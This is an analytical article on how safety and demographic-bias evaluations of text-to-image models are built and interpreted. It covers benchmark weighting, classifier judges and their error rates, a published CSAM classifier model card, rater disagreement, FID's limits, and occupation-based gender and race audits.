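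The published results cover every subcategory, so a reader can apply other weights. The second column of numbers below leaves out pornography, and the third gives it half the total weight and splits the rest equally among the other 12 subcategories.

| Model | Published average | Without pornography | Half pornography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixArt-α | 77.4% | 83.6% | 61.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
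| SDXL | 82.0% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 87.7% | 91.7% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 89.6% |

When pornography gets half the weight, PixArt-α is the safest model by a wide margin and Stable Diffusion 3 is the least safe. When pornography gets no weight, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the safest and Janus-Pro is the least safe. The pictures and the judge are the same in every column, and only the weights differ.

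Bavalatti and colleagues combined eight public collections, which hold 119,561 prompts, and found that about 49% of the prompts were sexual. No other type of harm exceeded 7.72%. The review lists discrimination, misinformation, self-harm, crime and harm to children among the neglected subjects, and found only 91 prompts about manipulation. A safety filter trained or tested on the combined set could score well overall while being nearly untested on most kinds of harm.

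The 49% comes largely from one collection, SafeGenExplicit56k, which supplies 55,993 of the prompts, nearly half the total, and consists of automatic captions for explicit images. Without it, sexual content would probably make up closer to a tenth of the total. The review counts I2P among the collections with a good spread of harms. So the 49% is a fair figure for the pooled prompts, but it isn't evidence that half of a typical collection is pornography.

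A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its variety. Thousands of near-identical prompts make a test look thorough but add little information. The captioning software behind SafeGenExplicit56k put the nonsense word "araffe" into its prompts nearly 3,000 times. In the combined collection, the ten most common words account for 11% of the text, and "woman" alone accounts for 3%.

About 98.4% of the prompts were in English. The share in other languages may be even smaller than the remaining 1.6%, because the language detector may have mistaken some gibberish for Swahili. It labelled 636 prompts as Swahili, more than any other language except English, and only 267 as French. These collections have 100 prompts in Hindi and two in Arabic, so they would hardly show it if a model were much easier to misuse in those languages.

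Category scores are also hard to interpret, because people disagree about which category a prompt belongs to and many prompts fit several. When Bavalatti and colleagues used a language model to relabel all the prompts, most of those the original researchers had filed under discrimination ended up under sexual content. In a sample the reviewers checked by hand, the model's labels were right for 96% of the sexual prompts but only 39% of those about fundamental rights.

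The review doesn't include T2ISafety or *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which both spread their prompts more evenly but still have gaps. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has no category for hate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that T2ISafety largely leaves out misinformation such as deepfakes. Neither study reports results by language.

### New methods, old models

Researchers also use benchmarks to test safety methods, mostly on old models. The Tianjin team tested nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Li and colleagues tested four on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method that steers each denoising step away from unsafe content without retraining the model. Its main experiments still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, four years after that model's release.

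The researchers say they reuse the prompts, settings and code from earlier studies because this gives "a consistent basis for comparison", though they acknowledge that it doesn't cover every way people use these models. This is a good reason, because if every new method ran on a different model, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the method or the model. Open weights matter too, although the paper doesn't mention them, since a method that intervenes at every denoising step can't run on a model available only through a company's website. But the need for open weights doesn't explain the choice of a 2022 model, because FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 can also be downloaded.

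The results of the two benchmarks can be compared to some extent, because they cover some of the same methods on nearly identical models. MACE, which retrains the model to forget a list of concepts, was among the strongest methods in both. Li and colleagues found that it cut the unsafe rate on toxic prompts from 47.3% to 20.1%. The Tianjin team found that it also damaged image quality more than most other methods did.

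Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws explicit nudity almost whenever a prompt asks for it, so a safety method has a lot to remove. A newer model whose developers already limited nudity has less, and what remains may be harder to suppress. For other harms, the old model is too easy a test. It often fails to draw a convincing illegal deal, for example, and the absence of a picture that the model couldn't have made is not evidence that a safety method works. Newer models also have different internal designs, and Ziv and Sharif's results with concept erasure on fast models show that a method can lose much of its effect when the design changes.

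*Decoupled Safety Control* includes one test on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. An existing safeguard called SAFREE let through nudity on 22 of 79 prompts (27.8%), and adding the new method reduced this to 3 (3.8%). The result is encouraging, but the test is small and covers only nudity. The paper tests seven kinds of harm on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the average probability that an image was inappropriate fell from 22.3% to 8.8% with both safeguards in place. Running that test on Stable Diffusion 3 as well would have kept the comparison with earlier work and shown whether the method reduces other harms on a newer model.

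Both benchmarks also test only single text prompts. The Tianjin team included Janus-Pro, and Li and colleagues included three other models that handle text and images together, but both gave these models the same prompts as the rest. So a good score on either benchmark is no evidence of how a model behaves when a user asks it to edit an uploaded photo or change a picture over several turns of a chat.

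## Who or what judges an image unsafe

A benchmark fixes the prompts, but a person or a classifier still has to decide which of the resulting images are unsafe. Researchers usually use a classifier because there are thousands of images per model, human review is slow and expensive, and the images can be upsetting. Classifiers differ in what they were built to detect, so a researcher who picks one also picks a definition of "unsafe".

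### The common classifiers

*NudeNet* is an object detector that draws boxes around body parts, labels each one as exposed or covered, and attaches a confidence score. The tester decides which labels count as unsafe and how high the score must be. The labels include feet and bellies as well as genitals, so two papers that report "NudeNet" rates may have counted different things. NudeNet has no labels for violence or hate, and it can miss a sexual scene in which everyone is dressed. It can also flag a marble statue as nudity.

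The *Stable Diffusion safety checker* relies on CLIP, which turns pictures and words into lists of numbers (vectors) that a program can compare. The checker holds vectors for 17 preset concepts and flags a picture if it comes too close to any of them:

flag if cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

Here x is the vector for the picture, cᵢ is the vector for concept i, and tᵢ is its threshold. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. All 17 concepts are sexual, so a bloody but non-sexual picture will usually pass. Researchers nevertheless use the checker to judge safety in general.

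*Q16* is also based on CLIP. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, a question about whether the data might offend, threaten or upset viewers. Its developers tuned it on photographs that people had rated for moral content, so it covers much more than nudity, but its standard is vaguer. A Q16 rate is roughly the share of pictures that resemble ones people found morally bad. Researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. This catches more unsafe pictures but also wrongly flags more safe ones. If one classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe pictures and the other 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair wrongly flags 6.9%.

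Newer judges are vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The tester supplies a picture and usually a written policy, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. Such a judge can in principle use context, for example to distinguish a knife on a chopping board from a knife at someone's throat. A tester can also change the policy without retraining the judge, although a small change in wording may change the verdicts. Examples include LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2, which gives separate verdicts on sexual, violent and dangerous content. Meta designed the vision version of Llama Guard 3 mainly to check conversations that include a picture, so testing it on pictures alone falls outside its main purpose.

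### How far four judges agreed

In their study of training data, Friedrich and colleagues ran four of these judges over the same images. Four of the five researchers had helped develop LlavaGuard, their main judge, which they used both to filter the training data and to grade the results. If LlavaGuard missed some kind of unsafe image in the training data, it would probably miss the same kind in the output, so the filtered model could have looked safer than it was. The other three judges provide a check on this.

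The table shows the share of images that each judge flagged. The last two columns cover images that two models generated from the 10,000 test prompts, the first trained on filtered data and the second on the original data. The kappa values are estimates from the published rates.

| Judge | Synthetic training images | Real web photographs | Kappa with LlavaGuard, training images | Generated, filtered data | Generated, original data |
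| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | about 0.35 | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 2.43% | 1.18% | about 0.2 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76% | 3.38% | about 0.04 | 9.2% | 11.0% |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged images at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma gave the same verdict on about 98.1% of the training images, but because both pass almost every image, they would agree on about 97.1% by chance. Kappa is therefore 1.0 / 2.9, or about 0.35, which most researchers would call weak agreement.

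When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even if judges agree on most images, so it helps to compare the flagged images directly. By the same arithmetic, ShieldGemma flagged a little over 40% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged, Llama Guard a little over a third, and the Stable Diffusion checker about 30%. The "1.2% unsafe" figure reflects one judge's verdicts, and another judge would have flagged a largely different set of images.

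How a researcher combines judges matters just as much. The strict four-judge filter removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, because it rejected any image that at least one of the other three judges flagged. At least two of the three flagged 1.0% of these images, and all three flagged 0.09%. The share counted as "unsafe" therefore varies by a factor of about 160 depending on the rule.

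Llama Guard was by far the strictest judge on the training images, but on the generated images it was one of the two most lenient. A judge's strictness therefore depends on the images, so a reader can't learn it once and allow for it. The judges also agreed more on real photographs than on synthetic images, and the study doesn't explain why.

Despite all this, all four judges ranked the six models from the text-encoder experiment in the same order, except that the Stable Diffusion checker gave the T5-Gemma and CLIP models the same rate (9.2%) on filtered data, where LlavaGuard's rates differed by 1.9 points. Under all four judges, the rate also rose as the share of flagged images in the training data increased from zero to 1.2% and then to 5%.

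The size of the effect varies more between judges. Filtering lowered the rate by 4.0 points according to LlavaGuard and by 1.8 points according to Llama Guard. The reductions are closer as a share of the original rate: 19% for LlavaGuard, 16% for both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, and 23% for the Stable Diffusion checker. LlavaGuard's figure is in the middle of that range, so there is no sign that using it twice exaggerated the benefit. The study supports the claim that filtering removed about a fifth of the unsafe output, but the four-point reduction is specific to LlavaGuard.

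### What judge errors do to a percentage

Agreement between judges doesn't show that any of them is right. For that, somebody has to compare a judge's verdicts with a trusted set of labels and measure its recall and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of truly safe images that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the percentage that a tester sees:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

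Suppose a model generates 10,000 images, of which 1% are unsafe, and the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. The judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe images and, by mistake, 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. With 288 images flagged, the tester reports an unsafe output rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Only 90 of the 288 are unsafe, so the judge's precision is 31%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

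true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs a very accurate false-alarm rate. Suppose the true rate is 2%. If the tester believes it is 1.5%, the corrected unsafe rate comes out at 1.6%, and if the tester believes it is 2.5%, the corrected unsafe rate comes out at 0.4%. Measuring the false-alarm rate accurately enough takes a lot of hand-checking. A tester who checks 1,000 safe images and finds 20 false alarms can only conclude that the false-alarm rate is between about 1.3% and 3.1%. The corrected unsafe rate could then be anything from zero to about 1.8%.

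The problem shrinks as the true rate grows. With the same judge and a true rate of 20%, the observed rate is 19.6%, and 92% of the flagged images are actually unsafe. Rates of 20% or more are common on adversarial prompts, so false alarms barely matter there, and the larger worry is the unsafe images the judge misses. False alarms matter most when a developer reports that a model almost never produces unsafe images.

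False alarms also make good models hard to compare. If a developer halves the true rate of unsafe images from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.4%. The observed rate would fall by about the same amount if the true rate stayed at 1% but the new model's pictures happened to cause fewer false alarms, at a rate of 1.6% instead of 2%. A reader who sees only the observed rates can't tell these two cases apart.

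The formula also shows why a ranking can survive a poor judge. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models' pictures, then:

observed difference = true difference × (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on every model, it shrinks the gap between them without reversing it, as long as its recall is higher than its false-alarm rate. Friedrich and colleagues compared versions of one network, so the judges probably made similar mistakes on all of them. Similar mistakes are much less likely when one model draws polished people and another draws mangled ones that a judge may take for injuries. If model A has a true unsafe rate of 1% and model B 1.5%, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe pictures and only 1% of B's, the tester measures 2.9% for A and 2.3% for B, and B looks safer even though it is less safe.

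Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the consensus, as OpenAI did with ten judgements, reduces random variation but does not correct consistent errors, such as mistaking ketchup for blood.

In Friedrich and colleagues' study, the classifier flagged about 1% of the images from safe prompts as unsafe, which they attribute to classifier noise. They may be right, but the counts would look the same if the classifier made no mistakes and the models really did produce one unsafe image in a hundred. The seven models produced only 71 flagged images from safe prompts in total, and a person could have checked those in an afternoon. Even then, the false-alarm rate on safe prompts wouldn't carry over to adversarial prompts, which lead to many more borderline images.

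### A classifier with published error rates

Companies seldom publish error rates for the classifiers that screen their images. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and described its performance in the *OpenAI CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*. Unlike fingerprint matching, which finds only known images, the classifier estimates from the picture itself whether it might be new abuse material. It also gives a separate signal for whether AI may have generated the picture. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hub, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

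This filter screens uploads rather than judging images in a benchmark, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI's card has separate sections on offline evaluation, which uses a prepared test set, and online evaluation, which uses live images, as well as a section on interpreting precision in the online case. That section is needed because precision falls when the unwanted images are rare, as with GPT-4o's filter for photos of children, and abuse images are much rarer than ordinary photos of children. An imaginary classifier with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would be correct in 99.9% of its flags on a test set in which half the images are abusive. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, it would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones per million uploads, a precision of 8%.

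According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on user-uploaded images its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second estimate follows from the first. If 52 flags catch what 100 used to, precision, the share of flagged images that contain abuse, must rise by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The estimates don't give the precision itself, which could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* notes that the figures come from OpenAI's own early evaluations.

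Three companies that tried the classifier before its release also gave numbers, and each measured something different:

- Reviewers for fal, which hosts image generators for developers, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* describes this as a test on production images that people had reviewed, so it is close to a live measure of precision. It covers only the flags the classifier was surest about, and precision would normally be lower for the rest.
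- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. A ban depends on the company's rules and on what else it knows about the user, so 25% isn't a precision figure.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. That is recall, and for one type of image.

The 72%, 25% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier's quality varies widely between customers.

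Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that publishing such figures is valuable in itself. Organisations can use them to decide where to set the flagging threshold and when to involve a human reviewer. Without comparable cards from other developers, nobody can tell how a classifier compares with others. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to detect new abuse material, and that developers have been reluctant to publish first because honest numbers attract criticism and possibly lawsuits.

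The card reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children at roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that these figures apply only if the test set is true to life, and that US racial categories don't measure what a person looks like in a photograph. They expect similar gaps in other classifiers, whose developers haven't published the figures.

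The same kind of gap could distort a test of an image generator. If a judge has lower recall on pictures of some groups of people, a model that draws those people more often will look safer than it is. The usual image judges might have such gaps, but a single overall recall figure would not show them.

How a developer built a classifier also affects what it misses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* contrasts classifiers trained on real abuse material with a cheaper approach that combines a nudity detector and an age estimator. The combined approach avoids handling illegal images, but it can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A company choosing between products usually can't find out which method a vendor used. Researchers who use NudeNet, a nudity detector, to measure sexual content in general can also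 miss images without explicit nudity.

Low precision does less harm in OpenAI's setting than in a benchmark. ROOST, a non-profit whose free review software includes the classifier, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that an organisation gets access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A false alarm therefore wastes a reviewer's time. In most benchmarks no one reviews the flags, so every false alarm counts towards the published rate.

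### Whose verdict a human label records

Human labels are the usual standard for checking an automatic judge, but people also disagree about the same picture. Researchers often ask a few raters per image and take the majority verdict. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) question that approach in *Whose View of Safety?*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, built a dataset called DIVE, in which a large pool of raters judged the results of 1,000 prompts, with many verdicts on each item. They recruited raters by combinations of traits, so that they could study older Black women, for example, and not only women or Black people as a whole. They report that demographic groups perceived harm significantly differently, and that the differences depended on the context.

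Each picture needs many verdicts because two raters can disagree for trivial reasons, such as one being tired or misreading the question. If two out of three people call a picture unsafe, a reader can conclude very little from the split. With 30 people, a pattern in which most of the women object and most of the men don't begins to suggest that the two groups judge the picture differently. Recruiting by combinations of traits makes this expensive. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so even one rater from each means 30 verdicts per picture.

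A majority vote can completely hide a split like that. Suppose 60 men and 40 women rate 1,000 pictures, 200 of which are degrading pictures of women. Every woman calls those 200 unsafe, every man calls them safe, and everyone calls the rest safe. The unsafe rate is 0% by majority vote, 8% if all the verdicts are averaged, and 20% if only the women's verdicts count. A real split would be less neat, but the rate would still depend on who the raters were. An automatic judge trained on the majority labels would learn to label such pictures safe, and would repeat that verdict on millions of images without any record that people had disagreed.

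Rastogi and colleagues argue for what they call pluralistic alignment, meaning that a system should understand diverse and often conflicting values and be steerable towards them. A good argument for this is that part of the disagreement over hateful or humiliating pictures probably reflects differences in knowledge rather than taste. People targeted by a symbol are more likely to recognise it, so outvoting them makes the label less accurate rather than more neutral. A written policy has the same problem, because whoever wrote it also has a particular background.

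The case for one fixed policy is also strong. A product has to show a picture or block it, and a user whose request is refused deserves a rule that doesn't depend on who reviewed it. Raters who apply a detailed written rule answer a narrower question ("does this show an exposed wound?") than raters who say whether a picture feels harmful, so they should agree more often. Fixed rules also allow comparisons over time, whereas a rate based on raters' feelings could change just because the raters did. The range of opinion is irrelevant for illegal material.

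Much of this dispute goes away once a tester states what the labels are meant to measure. The share of pictures that break a stated policy is the right figure for checking whether a developer follows its own rules, but it can't show whether those rules protect the people a picture is about. To judge that, a tester needs the ratings broken down by rater group. Benchmark developers could publish both measures from the same images if they kept the individual ratings instead of only the majority label. The breakdown is most useful for hate and humiliation, where the meaning of a picture depends on who is looking, and least useful for judging things like whether a body part is visible. A tester could limit the extra expense by sending only the pictures that raters disagree on to a larger pool.

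### What FID can miss

Judges of quality have faults too, and they matter because developers often defend a safety measure by saying that it costs no quality. The usual evidence is FID. To calculate it, a researcher runs real and generated images through Inception, an older network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and records 2,048 numbers for each image. FID then compares the averages of those numbers and how they vary together:

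FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the averages for the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ_g are the matrices that describe their variation, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when the averages and the matrices both match.

Two sets of images can match on the averages and covariances that FID compares and still look very different. Suppose that, on one of the 2,048 numbers describing each image, half the images in the first set score +1 and half score −1. In the second set, 98% score 0, 1% score about +7 and 1% score about −7. Both sets have an average of 0 and a variance of about 1, so FID registers no difference on this number, even though one image in 50 in the second set is far from the average. FID can therefore fail to detect damage that affects only a small share of images, as damage from a safety filter is likely to do.

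FID also rises when fewer images are used, so scores from 10,000 and 30,000 images aren't comparable. Friedrich and colleagues themselves note that at 10,000 images another measure, the kernel distance, is more reliable. The score also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Many papers use COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, so a model that makes polished illustrations scores worse. The SDXL paper reports that people preferred the model's pictures to those of earlier Stable Diffusion models even though its FID was worse.

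The training-data study gives a good example of a problem that FID didn't detect. The model trained on only 100,000 images had a COCO score of 26.5, the second best of the seven models and better than the 27.9 of the model trained on the full original collection. Those scores alone would suggest that cutting the data by almost 99% improved the model. On the images from the test prompts, its FID was only slightly worse than the others' (44.0, against 39.6 to 42.8). But its kernel distance based on DINO, a more recent network that learned from images without labels, was 71.1, against 33 to 38 for the other six. Friedrich and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety.

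Their claim that filtering doesn't measurably reduce quality rests on better evidence than FID alone. The filtered model scored 28.1 on COCO and the unfiltered one 27.9, and the kernel distance, which did detect the loss of variety, was slightly better for the filtered model (33.1 against 36.4). This is decent evidence that filtering did no broad damage. However, all seven models had a poor ImageReward score of around −1.2. These small models may not have had much quality to lose, so a developer of a large commercial model can't assume the same result.

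The COCO captions also describe ordinary scenes, where a filter for nudity and violence would do the least harm. A filter set to catch nearly all such content is likely to remove some pictures of swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and surgery, as well as some life drawing and war photography. To test for that, evaluators can prompt both models for pictures of these subjects and have people compare the results without knowing which model made which.

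## Audits of who appears in generated images

A model may draw nearly every nurse as a young white woman, a problem that safety judges can miss because each image is acceptable on its own. Researchers look for such patterns with an audit. They generate many images from a prompt that doesn't specify the person's appearance, such as "a photo of a nurse", and label the apparent gender, skin tone or age of the person in each image. They then compare each group's share with a reference, such as official labour statistics. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o with prompts like "a doctor" was a small audit of this kind.

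### *Stable Bias*

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), an early large audit, prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 with "Photo portrait of a" followed by each of 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For "laboratory technician", for example, it generated 210 images with each model.

Stable Bias does not assign a gender or ethnicity to the people in generated pictures, because they are invented and have neither. It uses two indirect methods instead. In the first, a captioning model described each picture and the researchers counted the words "man" and "woman". For the second, they made 2,040 reference pictures from 68 prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both. They sorted these by visual similarity into 24 clusters and checked which cluster each occupation picture was closest to. One cluster, made mostly from prompts for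 white men and for white people of unstated gender, was the closest match for 40% of the occupation pictures.

To compare the clusters with labour statistics, the researchers ranked the occupations by their share of women workers and split them into five equal groups, then did the same by share of Black workers.

| | Women, by captions, all jobs | "Woman" clusters, middle fifth of jobs | "Woman" clusters, top fifth | "Black" clusters, top fifth |
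| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US labour statistics | 47.0% | 47.1% | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.0% | 32.2% | 83.0% | 16.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33.5% | 23.1% | 78.3% | 16.1% |
| DALL·E 2 | 20.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 4.5% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the labour figures for jobs done almost entirely by men or almost entirely by women, but drew too few women in mixed jobs. DALL·E 2 drew too few women almost everywhere. Averaged over the five groups of jobs, the cluster method gives 38.6%, 33.6% and 17.6% women for the three systems, close to the caption counts.

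The comparison isn't quite like with like, though, because the Stable Diffusion figures describe models, while the DALL·E 2 figures describe a whole service, including any changes OpenAI made to users' prompts. The researchers could download both versions of Stable Diffusion, but they could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it was making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse, and many outsiders suspected that it did so by adding words to prompts. Luccioni and colleagues had no way to check this.

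### Three references, three verdicts

Suppose a model draws women in 30% of its pictures for some job. If 40% of the people who do the job are women, the model under-represents them by 10 points relative to the workforce. If women appear in 25% of the training images for that job, the model over-represents them by 5 points relative to its training data. It under-represents them by 20 points relative to an equal split between women and men.

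In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial models in the summer of 2025, generating one image per model for each of 75 occupations. A third of the occupations were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third balanced. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing tool he used. On average, 93.0% of the pictures of stereotypically male occupations showed men, who hold 81.1% of those jobs in the US. For the balanced occupations, 68.3% of the pictures showed men, who hold 49.8% of the jobs.

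Contreras writes that the models drew a smaller share of men in female-dominated jobs than the labour figures show, and so exaggerated that stereotype too. His averages show the opposite, with men in 22.5% of the pictures and 17.0% of the jobs, though the difference could be chance. He seems to have misread a minus sign, since a negative score on his scale means that the models weakened the stereotype. His data therefore support the claims that the models exaggerated the stereotype in male-dominated jobs and tilted towards men in balanced ones, but not that they exaggerated it in female-dominated jobs.

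The table shows the share of men for four of the 13 models.

| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Balanced jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US labour statistics | 81.1% | 17.0% | 49.8% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88.0% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

Contreras scored the models against equal shares, so Nova Canvas came first. Measured against the labour statistics, Nova Canvas did worse than the average model in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, because it drew too few men in the former (by 17 points) and too many in the latter (by 20). Imagen 4 Fast is the closest of these four to the US workforce. Gen-4 gave almost every job its stereotypical gender and exaggerated the gender imbalances in the labour statistics more than any other model. An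 audit that reported only the overall share of men would have made Gen-4 look very fair, because that share was 46.7%.

Each percentage in the table is based on about 25 images, so Nova Canvas's 64% is compatible with a true share of about 43% to 82%. Refusals add to the uncertainty. Amazon's other model, Titan, refused nine of the 25 prompts for male-dominated jobs, and 12 of the 16 images it made showed men. Contreras reports this as 75%, but if Titan had answered every prompt, the share could have been between 48% and 84%.

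The size of a measured gap also depends on which labour statistic the images are compared with. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) generated 100 images per occupation with each model and used a figure of 46% women for "cleaner". That figure blends two official categories, janitors (about 29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). The models drew women in 8% to 20% of the pictures, which is too few by any of the three figures, but the gap ranges from 9 points for the closest model against the janitor figure to 81 for the furthest against the housekeeping figure. Women hold 48% of US "scientist" jobs but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the models' pictures of scientists.

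### Prompts for "a person"

Some prompts have no obvious reference. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial products in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He generated 400 images with each product for each of four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. The table gives the share of images that his software classified as men.

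| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Google's product nearly always drew women. OpenAI's drew almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone", so an auditor who tried only one of the four phrases could have reported a strong bias toward either men or women. The pooled figure of 61.5% women describes neither product. The software also classified 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. Both figures are far above the white share of the US and world populations, so the choice of reference population hardly matters for race.

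A single distance from the reference is convenient for ranking models but can hide how they differ. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), the researchers wrote prompts that hint at race through a surname, a place or a job, such as "person with the last name Chen", and compared the pictures with US census data. They used total variation distance:

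TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is a group's share of the images and qᵢ is its share in the census. If 80% of a model's images show white people, 10% show Black people and 10% show others, and the census figures are 60%, 15% and 25%, the distance is ½ (20 + 5 + 15) = 20 points. To match the census, one image in five would have to show someone from a different group.

Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast effectively tied, averaging 0.310 and 0.312. But Imagen over-represented white people by 20% on the occupation prompts and under-represented Black people more than the other models did. Its share of Black people was below the census figure on every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Imagen also came closest to the labour statistics on gender in the table above, so a good result on one trait is weak evidence of a good result on another.

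### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

The training data are the hardest reference to use, because few outsiders can see them. Stable Diffusion is an exception, since it was trained on the public LAION collection. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines why models would exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, as earlier studies had found, when training rewards them for matching that data.

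They took 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For the reference they searched LAION for captions that mention the occupation. A classifier labelled both sets of images. They then calculated:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, T is the percentage in the training images, and A is how many percentage points further G is than T from an even split of 50%. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average A for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

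They attribute this to a difference between how people caption pictures and how auditors write prompts. Captions tend to state gender when it is unexpected. In training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% of those for men. The auditor's prompt never states gender, so it resembles only the captions that don't. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and in 10% of the rest. Measured against the images whose captions didn't state a gender, A = 40 − 40 = 0, so there is no exaggeration.

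They repeated the calculation with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts.

| Comparison | Average A, in points |
| --- | --- |
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

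Matching the captions removes about two-thirds of the apparent exaggeration, a large correction to the earlier claims. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a caption says "female mechanic", the model draws a woman about 98% of the time, so agreement is nearly guaranteed. For captions without gender words, the corresponding figure was 2.05. The exaggeration that remains after matching also depends on the prompt: it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" one. Seshadri and colleagues don't claim to explain the rest.

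Their average also leaves out occupations where the generated images lean the opposite way from the data. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which matched pictures to prompts by a different method, found that the images for "aide" leaned the opposite way from LAION. It also found a bias in the images of teachers although the training data had almost none, while for "coach" the bias was about equal in both. So the average can be good even when the images for single occupations are far from the data. These results are for Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, whose text encoder, CLIP, learned from data that nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

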